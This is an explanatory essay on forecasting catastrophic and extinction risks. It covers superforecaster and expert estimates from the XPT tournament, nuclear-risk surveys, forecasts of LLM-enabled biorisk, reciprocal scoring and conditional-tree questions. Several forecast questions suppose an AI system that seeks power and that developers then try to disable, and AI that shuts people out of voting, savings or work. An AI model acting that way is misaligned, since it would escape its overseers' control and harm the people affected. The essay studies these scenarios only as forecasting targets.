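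The Forecasting Research Institute identifies nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and harvests would fail, as a major source of disagreement about extinction. Some participants thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that a global nuclear war would. Sceptics suspected some researchers of writing as campaigners for arms control, though one team said it couldn't tell whether the campaigning or the alarming models came first. Participants also noted that a great-power war would mostly hit the northern hemisphere and that some people live on remote islands or in the Arctic.

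Eighty years of experience with nuclear weapons provide some evidence about whether leaders will use them, but nobody has observed what a large nuclear war does to the climate. Even the evidence about use is ambiguous. Most XPT forecasters put the base rate of nuclear catastrophe at zero, since Hiroshima and Nagasaki fell far below the tournament's threshold, while others counted one or two hostile uses in 77 years. Either way, the record is too short to rule out a high yearly risk.

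Superforecasters sometimes gave higher estimates than experts for smaller biological disasters. Their median forecast was 0.68 laboratory escapes killing at least 1,000 people by 2050, compared with 0.5 for the experts. They expected about 0.19 biological attacks killing more than 100,000, while the experts' median was zero. But experts gave a 10.25% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity, compared with 4% for superforecasters.

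Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates to the events that would lead to a disaster. The experts may also have been thinking of routes the questions left out, such as an AI system acting on its own. Experts who thought a large attack was unlikely may also have answered zero because it was the most likely number of attacks, although the question asked for an average.

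Superforecasters sometimes depart far from the base rate. Participants most often put the historical rate of natural epidemics killing more than 1% of humanity at 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which implies a 20% to 24% chance by 2100. Experts forecast 8.14% and superforecasters 3.63%. Many participants cited vaccines, antibiotics and disease surveillance, which are good reasons to go below the base rate, but superforecasters had to be confident in these mechanisms to cut it by a factor of about six.

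### The 2024 survey of nuclear specialists

The XPT had only about a dozen nuclear experts. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 110, along with 41 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. It asked respondents for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045, a hundred years after Hiroshima.

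| Group | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear experts | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| Public | 10% | 1% to 35% |

Experts and superforecasters gave similar answers about how nuclear weapons policy works. They chose between statements about whether deterrence is fragile, whether a first strike would lead to retaliation, whether the world should aim for total disarmament, and whether nuclear energy spreads weapons. Williams and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the groups on any of these.

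Experts and superforecasters disagreed more about how likely dangerous events were than about what those events would lead to. Experts gave a 5% chance of fighting between Russia and the United States that killed 500 people in a year by 2030, and superforecasters gave 1.8%. Both groups said such fighting would roughly triple the risk of nuclear catastrophe. For a nuclear launch by a country that mistakenly believed it was under attack, the experts' median was 1.3% and the superforecasters' was 0.1%, and both groups said a launch would also triple the risk. Superforecasters thought Iran was slightly more likely to acquire a nuclear weapon by 2030 than experts did, at 30% compared with 25%.

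The superforecasters' 1% in 2024 is hard to reconcile with the XPT. In 2022, superforecasters in the XPT gave a 1.8% chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, by 2050. At the same yearly rate, the chance over the 21 years to 2045 would be about 1.3%. The 2024 group gave a lower probability to a death toll one-eightieth as large. The two groups had different members, and the invasion of Ukraine was more recent in 2022, but the lower death toll should normally be much more likely to be reached. Experts' forecasts fit that expectation, since their 2022 median scales to about 2.5% and they gave 5% in 2024. Superforecasters' small probabilities therefore seem to vary by at least a factor of two for reasons unrelated to the size of the danger.

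The survey also asked how much six policies would reduce the risk. Both groups thought the most effective would be a secure network for leaders of nuclear-armed states to talk to each other in a crisis. Experts estimated it would cut the risk by 25%, and superforecasters estimated 15%. Next came "failsafe reviews", in which each country looks for ways its own weapons could be launched by accident or mistake. Experts estimated these would cut the risk by 20%, and superforecasters estimated 10%. For all six policies together, the estimates were 50% from experts and 42% from superforecasters.

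Experts and superforecasters would therefore give a government similar advice about which policies to try first, but different advice about how much to spend on them. The experts' median estimate of the reduction in risk from all six policies was 2 percentage points, while the superforecasters' was 0.3.

### The risk to London in March 2022

Two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the forecasting group Samotsvety (2022) and several other forecasters with good records estimated that a Londoner had about a 24 in a million chance of dying in a nuclear explosion within a month. For someone with 50 years left to live, that is an expected loss of about ten hours. The group didn't recommend leaving the city.

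The estimate multiplies several probabilities:

1. The group gave a 0.067% chance of a nuclear exchange between NATO and Russia that killed at least one person.
2. It put the chance of a weapon hitting London at about 0.01%, which implies roughly a 15% chance if an exchange occurred.
3. The final 24 in a million implies that about a quarter of the risk of a strike would translate into a risk of death.

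In a reply two weeks later, *Nuclear expert comment on Samotsvety nuclear risk forecast*, Scoblic (2022) called the forecast's reasoning questionable. He criticized the individual probabilities, starting with the chance of a nuclear exchange. He noted that nuclear experts distrust such forecasts because there are so few historical cases to compare. Samotsvety attributed its low estimate mainly to a low baseline risk and to its view that escalation to attacks on civilians was even less likely.

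An error in the estimated chance of a nuclear exchange carries through to the expected loss, and detailed work on who would survive an explosion can't correct it. If the chance were ten times higher and nothing else changed, the expected loss would be about 100 hours instead of ten.

The forecasters' eight individual estimates also ranged from under a minute of life lost to about two days, a factor of nearly 3,000. This spread is much larger than the fivefold gap between experts and superforecasters in the 2024 survey.

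Skilled forecasters disagreed again in October 2022. Samotsvety gave a 16% chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year, while the final forecast of the XPT's superforecasters was a 1.5% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people anywhere by 2024. A weapon used on a battlefield might kill fewer people than that, but both forecasts could be right only if fewer than one in ten such uses would kill more than 1,000. Russia didn't use one, which was the most likely outcome under both forecasts. Forecasters with good short-run records can therefore disagree about nuclear risk, even over a year.

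### AI and human-caused epidemics

The 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about how large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, could affect the risk of a human-caused epidemic. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance per year of an epidemic that killed 100,000 people, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Over ten years, a constant yearly risk of 0.3% amounts to about 3%, and 1.5% to about 14%.

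The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the top generalist forecasters gave similar answers. When told which change to consider, they raised their estimates about as much as the specialists did.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts and superforecasters both predicted AI wouldn't reach these abilities until at least 2030. But within months of the survey, tests with the research group SecureBio showed that OpenAI's o3 model could already match the virologists. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* says AI had probably reached another of the abilities too.

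Participants should therefore have raised their estimates of the current risk about fivefold, according to their own conditional forecasts. They could reasonably have raised them less, because someone who learns that AI passed a test five years early may decide that the test was easier than it looked, or that passing it matters less in a real laboratory. Experts also said that safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders would bring the risk back close to 0.3%. Even so, both groups underestimated the risk because they expected AI to change it too late, although they had a reasonable account of how that change might happen.

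### Alarm, neglect or recruitment

How the XPT recruited its experts probably explains part of the gap. Some came through organisations that work on existential risk and through a forum for effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about human extinction. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. The institute expects its biorisk experts to be more worried than people at an ordinary global health security conference. Eight of the 14 biorisk experts who started were graduate students.

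The nuclear medians support this explanation. Nuclear experts and experts on other subjects both gave an 8% chance of nuclear catastrophe by 2100, and general existential-risk specialists gave 7.2%. If knowledge of nuclear weapons had caused the disagreement with superforecasters, the experts on other subjects should have been closer to the superforecasters' 4%. Nuclear knowledge may have mattered more for extinction, where nuclear experts gave 0.55% and experts on other subjects gave 0.19%.

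But recruitment through the existential-risk community can't explain the fivefold gap in the 2024 survey, because Williams and colleagues found their experts through professional organisations, think-tank staff pages and the author lists of reports. They also asked people to nominate two colleagues who would agree with them about nuclear risk and two who wouldn't. Few participants came from Russia, China or Korea, and few came from government. People may also have entered the field because they were already worried, as in the earlier example of biology graduates. The survey slightly supports this, since more experienced experts didn't give significantly different probabilities of catastrophe. If studying nuclear weapons made people more worried, those who had studied them longest should have given higher probabilities.

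The idea that experts are generally alarmist fits the results less well. Experts gave lower estimates than superforecasters for several smaller biological disasters and for an Iranian nuclear weapon, and lower estimates than the public for nuclear catastrophe. Their forecasts about nuclear weapons have sometimes looked too pessimistic in hindsight. In a 2005 survey of 79 specialists in proliferation and national security, the median estimate of the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years was 20%, and none happened. But as with the 1997 forecasts of nuclear war, a decade without an attack is only weak evidence that the specialists were wrong.

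Neglect of mechanisms also cannot explain every gap. XPT participants discussed nuclear winter at length and disagreed about whether the models were right, and the generalists in the 2025 study responded to a specified AI capability much as biologists did. In both cases, somebody had pointed out the mechanism. Superforecasters could still overlook a mechanism that nobody points out, and this would be hardest to detect in their unexplained 0.01% estimate for extinction from engineered pathogens.

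The available studies can't distinguish between these explanations in the case of extinction. The 2024 survey drew on a broad group of experts but concerned 10 million deaths, and the main question in the 2025 study concerned 100,000. A better test would be to ask broadly recruited specialists and superforecasters for the probability that a nuclear war or pandemic that had already killed a tenth of humanity would go on to kill almost everyone else, and to have them write down their reasons.

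## Whether short-run accuracy predicts views on long-run risk

Nobody can score the XPT's forecasts for 2100 yet, but some of its questions had early deadlines. If short-run accuracy is evidence about who is right on extinction risk, the participants who have been most accurate so far should lean towards one side of the dispute. The institute that ran the tournament found that they don't lean towards either side.

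### The first 38 questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved. These 38 concerned AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. The Forecasting Research Institute summarised the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, published in September 2025.

Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public scored far lower, 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

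Individual participants nevertheless failed to beat two simple rules, one that always predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly, and both rules do well on those. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat the trend rule.

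The largest surprises were in AI. The table shows the probabilities that each group had given to what AI systems went on to achieve.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

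Each result favours the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but that overstates the evidence, because all four results probably have the same cause, which is that AI improved faster than expected. The results also concern the pace of AI, which is only part of the disagreement about its dangers.

By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

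Superforecasters expected less change than experts in both AI and climate technology. This made them less accurate than experts on AI and more accurate on climate technology, so the overall tie depends partly on the mix of questions. A tournament with more questions about AI and fewer about hydrogen might have put the experts ahead. Taking the median forecast wouldn't have prevented the mistakes about AI, because a median cancels independent errors, and most participants erred in the same direction.

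### Accuracy and estimates of extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Knowing which of the tournament's forecasters were most accurate in the short run therefore doesn't help someone choose between high and low estimates of these risks.

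A real relationship could still exist, because an average over 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill. The reliability of a score is the share of its variation that comes from lasting differences between people. If the only noise is in the accuracy score:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability)

If the reliability is 0.3, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.16. In a sample of 169 people, chance often produces correlations of up to 0.15 in either direction, so the study would detect this relationship only slightly more than half the time. Dropouts would make detection even less likely. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the XPT, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters left before the end.

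More questions would make the accuracy scores more reliable. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, says it takes about 100 different questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. If 38 questions give a reliability of 0.3, 100 similar ones would give about 0.53, and a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.22. Questions whose outcomes share a cause, like the four about AI, add less reliability.

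The participants were also all fairly skilled, which weakens any correlation between skill and risk estimates. If accuracy and risk estimates had a correlation of 0.4 in the general population, but accuracy varied only half as much among participants, the correlation among participants would be about 0.21, and noise would lower it further. Including less skilled people probably wouldn't have settled the dispute, though, since college graduates' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI fell between the medians of the two sides.

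The XPT report, quoted in the same discussion of the announcement, found "surprisingly high levels of agreement" on 45 shorter-run indicators between the people most and least concerned about AI. Forecasters who give the same answers get the same scores, so even with thousands of participants, questions on which the two sides agree couldn't show which side is more accurate.

Karger and colleagues report that the strongest believers in AI risk made unusually extreme long-range forecasts but not unusually extreme short-range ones. They suggest that people look more freely for evidence that confirms their views when the result is unlikely to embarrass them. That may be true, but the pattern could also arise without bias, because someone who thinks AI will become dangerous after 2040 has no reason to predict anything extraordinary for 2025.

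### Transfer without a correlation

The near-zero correlations mean that measured accuracy doesn't support either side, but they don't show that accuracy fails to transfer. Transfer depends on whether accurate forecasters' estimates for 2100 are closer to the truth, which was unknown at the time of the study.

Suppose the true risk is 1%. The two forecasters who are most accurate on short-run questions estimate it at 0.8% and 1.25%, while the two least accurate estimate it at 0.1% and 10%. Skill has transferred very well, since the more accurate pair are much closer to 1%. But each pair has one estimate above the true risk and one below it by the same factor, so the correlation between short-run accuracy and the logarithm of estimated risk is zero.

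Researchers could look for this pattern by comparing how widely estimates vary among the most and least accurate participants. If the most accurate disagreed as much as everyone else, their skill would be doing little to narrow the range. Closer agreement among them would be encouraging, though they could still all be wrong.

Even a strong correlation between short-run accuracy and low estimates of long-run risk wouldn't have proved that forecasting skill transfers. Forecasters who habitually expect little change could do well on short-run questions and also give low long-run estimates, whether or not the true risk is low.

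Other forecasting records don't clearly favour the sceptics. In another comment on the announcement, a reader pointed out that some forecasters with especially strong records, including the Samotsvety group and Metaculus, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The Forecasting Research Institute lists a Metaculus estimate of 1.9% for extinction from AI by 2100, five times the superforecasters' median. The commenter warned that these were a few hand-picked examples from an overlapping community.

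### Predicting what other forecasters will say

The XPT also measured intersubjective accuracy, which is skill at predicting other forecasters' answers. The method comes from *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021). Organisers divide good forecasters into separate groups and ask each person to predict another group's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes, which organisers can pay within days.

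The idea is that people will look for the truth if they expect others to. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a blog post about the method, describes the most accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer people choose because they expect others to choose it.

People rewarded for agreeing could settle on an answer other than the truth. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They can say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling, and they win a prize only if all three agree. Each of these answers is stable once all three have chosen it, because anyone who switches loses the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that at least one of the three always models the question carefully, and expect careful people to reach the same answer, their best strategy is to model it carefully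 too.

A more general model assumes that each forecaster receives some information about the truth, which gets more precise as she puts in more effort. She wants to be close both to the truth and to the average of the others' forecasts. The forecast that suits her best is:

best forecast = (*a* × her estimate of the truth + *b* × what she expects others to say) / (*a* + *b*)

Here *a* is how much she cares about the truth and *b* how much she cares about the prize. If she believes that everyone else's information is unbiased, her best guess of their average is her own estimate, so she reports it honestly. If she thinks the others are biased, the method gives her a reason to misreport her estimate. Someone who believes the risk is 6%, expects the others to say 1%, and cares four times as much about the prize as about the truth would report 2%.

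Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem but argue that people would not expect a panel with a strong record to be biased. That argument may hold for next month's oil price, but many AI experts think superforecasters are biased about AI. The XPT avoided the distortion by asking participants, on each long-run question, for both their own forecast and their prediction of what others would say.

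A forecaster also has a reason to ignore information she thinks nobody else has. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. But in an argument about AI, both teams may have read the same article and disagree about whether it is right.

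### The experiment on reciprocal scoring

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online. Participants answered ten questions forecasting quantities such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices on 30 June. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. They told the first group that prizes would go to the forecasts closest to the outcomes, the second that prizes would go to those closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the third that winners would be drawn at random.

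On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for people judged against outcomes, −0.52 for those judged against superforecasters and −0.34 for those whose accuracy didn't matter. The difference between the first two groups could easily be due to chance, but both did significantly better than the third. On a second measure, which used the participants' full range of estimates, people judged against superforecasters did slightly but significantly worse than those judged against outcomes.

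Reciprocal scoring can therefore motivate people about as well as ordinary scoring when the outcome is less than four weeks away. At that range, the superforecasters' answers were a good substitute for the truth, since 17 who took the same survey had a median error score of −0.87. The experiment couldn't show what happens when the superforecaster panel is badly wrong.

In a second study, two teams of a dozen strong forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how various policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. The teams converged, and the researchers say the resulting recommendations hold up well in hindsight. But the convergence adds little support for the estimates, because the prize rewarded agreement.

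### Knowing the truth or knowing the consensus

In the XPT, superforecasters were better than experts at predicting others' forecasts. Within both groups, people with higher reciprocal scores also gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the median forecasts for AI by 2100 from the top fifth on this measure:

| Group | Catastrophe | Extinction |
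|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Superforecasters in the top fifth | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| AI experts in the top fifth | 3% | 0.24% |

If intersubjective accuracy is a good guide to accuracy about 2100, this is the best evidence from the XPT that the low estimates are right. The experts in the top fifth even gave extinction a lower probability than the median superforecaster. But the top fifth included only five experts, along with 16 superforecasters.

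The score may instead measure how well people know the consensus. Superforecasters were better than experts at predicting other superforecasters, but the two groups were equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so they had more opportunity to learn how their colleagues think. This familiarity doesn't directly explain why the better-scoring experts also gave lower estimates, unless those experts knew superforecasters best.

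Projection could explain part of the pattern. People who are very worried about AI may assume that others are fairly worried too, and Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. People who see almost no danger could make the opposite mistake, but a score based on squared distances in percentage points would hardly penalise them. If the group's median is 0.38%, a prediction of 0.04% misses by 0.34 points and a prediction of 4% misses by 3.62. Both are wrong by about a factor of ten, but the second receives more than 100 times the penalty.

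The Mathematical Olympiad question shows how far consensus can be from the truth. The superforecasters' answer was 2.3%, so under reciprocal scoring, a participant who predicted that answer would have received full marks whether or not AI then reached gold level.

In their 2022 report, Karger and colleagues call intersubjective measures a "silver standard" and advise trusting them only where they have been shown to reduce noise, reduce bias or predict real outcomes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, some evidence suggests that reciprocal scores correlate with short-range accuracy, but there is not enough to say whether they correlate with accuracy over decades. In the XPT, people with better reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk, while people with better short-run accuracy did not. This discrepancy is a reason for caution, though the accuracy score is too noisy to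 rule out a link between short-run accuracy and risk estimates.

### Questions due in 2030

The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to examine whether the people who were accurate at first are still accurate after eight years, and whether the best forecasters over that period hold different views about extinction. If accuracy clearly persists, that would support the second premise over a much longer horizon than the original tournaments covered. A weak correlation would be harder to interpret, because if the early and later scores each had a reliability of 0.3, even perfectly correlated skills would produce a correlation of only 0.3.

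Some questions could help directly with the dispute about AI. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, and if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1. Other questions cover the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, spending on computer research and the cost of green hydrogen.

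The forecasts of catastrophe by 2030 will be much less useful. Superforecasters gave AI a 0.01% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity by then, and experts gave it 0.35%. If no such catastrophe occurs, the evidence will favour the superforecasters by 1.003 to 1. Participants also stopped updating on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, so many of them may no longer hold the opinions that will be scored in 2030.

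## Conditional trees and intermediate questions

The XPT's organisers hoped that its short-run questions would give early warning of the long-run risks. But the two sides agreed on many of those questions, so the results can't show who is right about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute and Morris conclude that some of the questions were poor predictors of the risks. Alternatively, the two sides may expect much the same world until 2030 and disagree only about what comes later, in which case better questions for 2030 wouldn't help much.

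One remedy is to choose questions whose answers would most change the forecast of the distant event. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* credits Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock with an early version, in which "clusters of questions" give early signs of which imagined future is emerging. A conditional tree is a diagram that quantifies such signs. It branches on whether each nearer event happens and gives the probability of the distant outcome at the end of each path.

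### Two people and a warning sign

Suppose one person gives a catastrophe a 20% chance and another gives it 1%. They agree on a warning sign, which has an 80% chance of appearing by 2030 if the catastrophe is coming and a 30% chance if it isn't. The worried person should therefore expect the sign with a probability of:

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.16 + 0.24 = 40%

Cases in which the catastrophe is coming make up 0.16 of that 0.40, so if the sign appears, her estimate should rise to 40%. The same arithmetic gives the other figures:

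| | Worried person | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 20% | 1% |
| Chance that the sign appears | 40% | 30.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it appears | 40% | 2.6% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it doesn't | 6.7% | 0.3% |

Both people change their estimates a lot, but an onlooker learns little about which of them to trust. The sign's appearance favours the worried person by 40 to 30.5, or 1.3 to 1, and its absence favours the sceptic by 69.5 to 60, or 1.2 to 1. If the sign appears, it multiplies both people's odds by 2.7, which widens the gap between their probabilities from 19 percentage points to 37.

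If five signs of this strength all appeared, and they were independent of one another given whether the catastrophe happens, they would favour the worried person by about 12 to 1. But no number of missing signs could favour the sceptic by more than 1.24 to 1, because he gives no catastrophe a 99% chance and she already gives it 80%.

A sign with few false alarms would also be better. If it had only a 1% chance of appearing when no catastrophe was coming, its appearance would favour the worried person by 9.4 to 1. But the sceptic would then give it less than a 2% chance of appearing, and its absence would still favour the sceptic by only 1.2 to 1.

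### How experts' warnings became questions

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a method for finding informative signs. They interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk for about an hour each. Most of the experts were very worried, and 13 put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 above 10%.

The interviews usually followed these steps:

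1. The interviewee gave a probability of extinction from AI by 2100.
2. The interviewer asked for events that could happen by an early date, often 2030, and would raise that probability the most. Each had to be at least 10% likely.
3. The interviewee chose the best event, or combined several, and gave a new probability of extinction assuming it happened.
4. They repeated this for two later dates, to trace a path of increasingly strong signals.

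The researchers offered $1,000 to interviewees whose suggestions led to the most valuable questions. Question writers then had to make the suggestions precise enough to resolve. One expert imagined AI leaving many people "locked out of control of their own destiny" in some important administrative domain. The writers turned this into five conditions, any one of which would count. One was that AI systems stop at least 5% of a democracy's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

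This process produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters, all of whom put the probability of extinction from AI below 1%, spent about a minute on each so the researchers could pick the most promising. Five of the researchers' colleagues and collaborators, who knew the worried experts' views well, stood in for the experts at this stage. They were poor substitutes, since a question the researchers had picked at random from the bottom half of the list later ranked second among the experts' 2030 questions.

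The eight superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each of 13 questions, two of which came from Metaculus for comparison. All eight had been sceptics in the 2023 study described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Eleven experts, who had less time, each answered three or six of the questions, chosen at random.

### Measuring how informative a question is

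McCaslin and colleagues define the value of information as the amount by which a person expects an answer to change their forecast:

value = P(yes) × D(forecast after yes) + P(no) × D(forecast after no)

D measures how far the new probability, *q*, is from the current one, *p*, using the earlier formula for evidence per question:

D = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

This is how much a person expects to gain in logarithmic score by moving from *p* to *q*, if *q* is right. An almost impossible event therefore gets a low value, even if it would greatly change someone's forecast.

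Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% has less uncertainty to remove than someone who puts it at 20%. To make their results comparable, the researchers divide a question's value to each person by what that person would gain from learning for certain whether extinction will happen. The warning sign in the example scores 17% of this maximum for the worried person and 9% for the sceptic.

A second measure, the value of discrimination, is how much two people can expect an answer to reduce their disagreement. For the warning sign, the expected reduction is only about 9%. A question can therefore be informative for both people and still leave most of their disagreement unresolved.

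### Which questions were most informative

The table gives average values as a percentage of the maximum. The researchers asked only the superforecasters the question about mass deaths, in a later survey. The last row concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. An "aligned" AI is one that reliably does what people intend.

| Event | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
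|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the response barely reduces the risk of a repeat | 2050 | 6.3% | not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of voting, travel, their savings, the internet, housing or work | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
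| Specialists think that small groups could soon afford to make an extinction-level pathogen | 2030 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| AI investment is high, but alignment looks very hard and politicians pay too little attention | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No aligned AGI exists | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

The rankings are fragile. One superforecaster gave the second event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, a combination worth 25% of the maximum. The other seven superforecasters averaged about 0.5% of the maximum. McCaslin and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any two questions in either group.

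Experts found the interview questions due between 2050 and 2070 about nine times as informative as those due by 2030, and this result does appear to be more than noise. It fits the possibility that the two sides disagree mainly about what happens later. It also means the answers most likely to change the experts' minds are decades away.

The two groups also interpreted some events in opposite ways. If no aligned AGI existed by 2070, experts would on average raise their estimate of extinction by half, while superforecasters would lower theirs by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that superforecasters took the absence of aligned AGI to mean there would probably be no AGI at all. In the earlier example, both people agreed on what the sign meant. When people disagree about that, they have to settle it before the result can count for either side. *The promise of conditional forecasting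 for parameterizing our models of the world* recommends conditional forecasts for very long-run questions but notes that people in a dispute may see the world in different terms.

The answers will do little to settle the disagreement, because the two groups differ much less about the intermediate events than about extinction. Experts gave extinction from AI an average probability of 16.8%, 67 times the superforecasters' 0.25%. But on the 13 intermediate questions that both groups answered, no result would favour either group's average forecast by more than about 2.3 to 1. On the question about disabling a power-seeking AI, experts said 54% and superforecasters 38%, so a "yes" would favour the experts by 1.4 to 1, almost the same as in the example.

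### Comparison with popular questions

McCaslin and colleagues also had the superforecasters rate ten popular questions about AI from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, a statistically significant difference. Among later questions they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could have been chance. The superforecasters thought they would learn almost nothing about extinction from two of the popular questions, which were about chess and films. Questions about harm from AI made up 20% of the topics from the interviews, compared with 7% on the sites.

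The comparison favoured the interview questions because most of them had already passed a filter based partly on the same superforecasters' quick answers, whereas the researchers picked the site questions by popularity. A fairer test would have applied the same filter to the site questions, of which there were more than 250. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that people on these sites mostly pick questions that interest them for their own sake.

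Informative questions may also attract fewer forecasters. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) invites the public to forecast extinction from AI and four of the most informative signs. It also includes conditional pairs, which ask for one forecast if an event happens and another if it doesn't. By October 2024, only 12 people had answered Metaculus' *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down*, giving a 70% chance that developers would shut down an AI for seeking power. By January 2025, 16 had answered Metaculus' *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, giving a 7.9% chance. By comparison, the most popular Manifold question in the study had 1,023 traders. The public's 70% forecast is higher than both groups' averages in the study and its 7.9% forecast is lower than both, so even forecasts of the signs vary widely.

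### Forecasts that remain unscored

Researchers can score the forecast of a sign once it appears or fails to appear, but not the claim that the sign should double or halve the estimated risk of extinction. The value of information has the same limitation, because it measures how much people say an answer would change their minds, not whether they would be right to change them. A question can therefore rate highly because people are mistaken about what its answer would show.

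Conditional forecasts are also hard to make. Many participants first gave answers that contradicted each other. For example, someone might give extinction a 1% chance, a sign a 20% chance, and extinction a 10% chance if the sign appears. The last two numbers imply a 2% chance that both happen, so the overall chance of extinction must be at least 2%, not 1%. The survey asked people to correct such answers, but consistent numbers can still be wrong. The institute has also tried conditional trees on baseball games, where researchers can check every forecast in the tree, though success there might not carry over to forecasts of extinction.

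Long-run forecasts can also change for reasons that aren't in the tree. In July 2023 the superforecasters' average for extinction from AI was 0.25%. When seven of them considered combinations of four signs in early 2024, their average was 0.94%. Two had roughly quadrupled their estimates, and the other five hadn't changed theirs. News about AI may have persuaded those two, or the exercise itself may have altered their answers, as the wording of a question can. In the same survey, the seven said that seeing all four signs would multiply the risk by 10.7, and seeing none would cut it to 0.3 times its current level.

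A sudden catastrophe might come without any sign. Suppose this is true of half the possible catastrophes in the earlier example, so the sign has only its ordinary 30% chance of appearing before them. The sign's overall chance of appearing before a catastrophe then falls from 80% to 55%. If it doesn't appear, the worried person should lower her estimate from 20% to only 13.8%, instead of 6.7%. The interviews probably missed many dangers of this kind because the interviewers asked for a series of increasingly strong signals.

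### Reputational bets

Even when a sign appears, people can decide afterwards that it meant less than they had said. Tetlock and colleagues propose that opposing schools of thought negotiate "Bayesian reputational bets" in advance. In the example, the sceptic would publicly promise to move from 1% to 2.6% if the sign appears, and the worried person would promise to move from 20% to 6.7% if it doesn't. Neither would have to stake any money, but a public scorecard would record whether they kept their promises. They can make such bets decades before anyone knows whether the catastrophe will happen.

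The institute's plans for later tournaments have a similar aim. Each side would first have to show that it understands the other's arguments, for instance by passing an ideological Turing test, in which people try to argue their opponents' view as convincingly as a real supporter would. Both sides would then agree on which nearer events would change their estimates, and focus on writing questions about those events.

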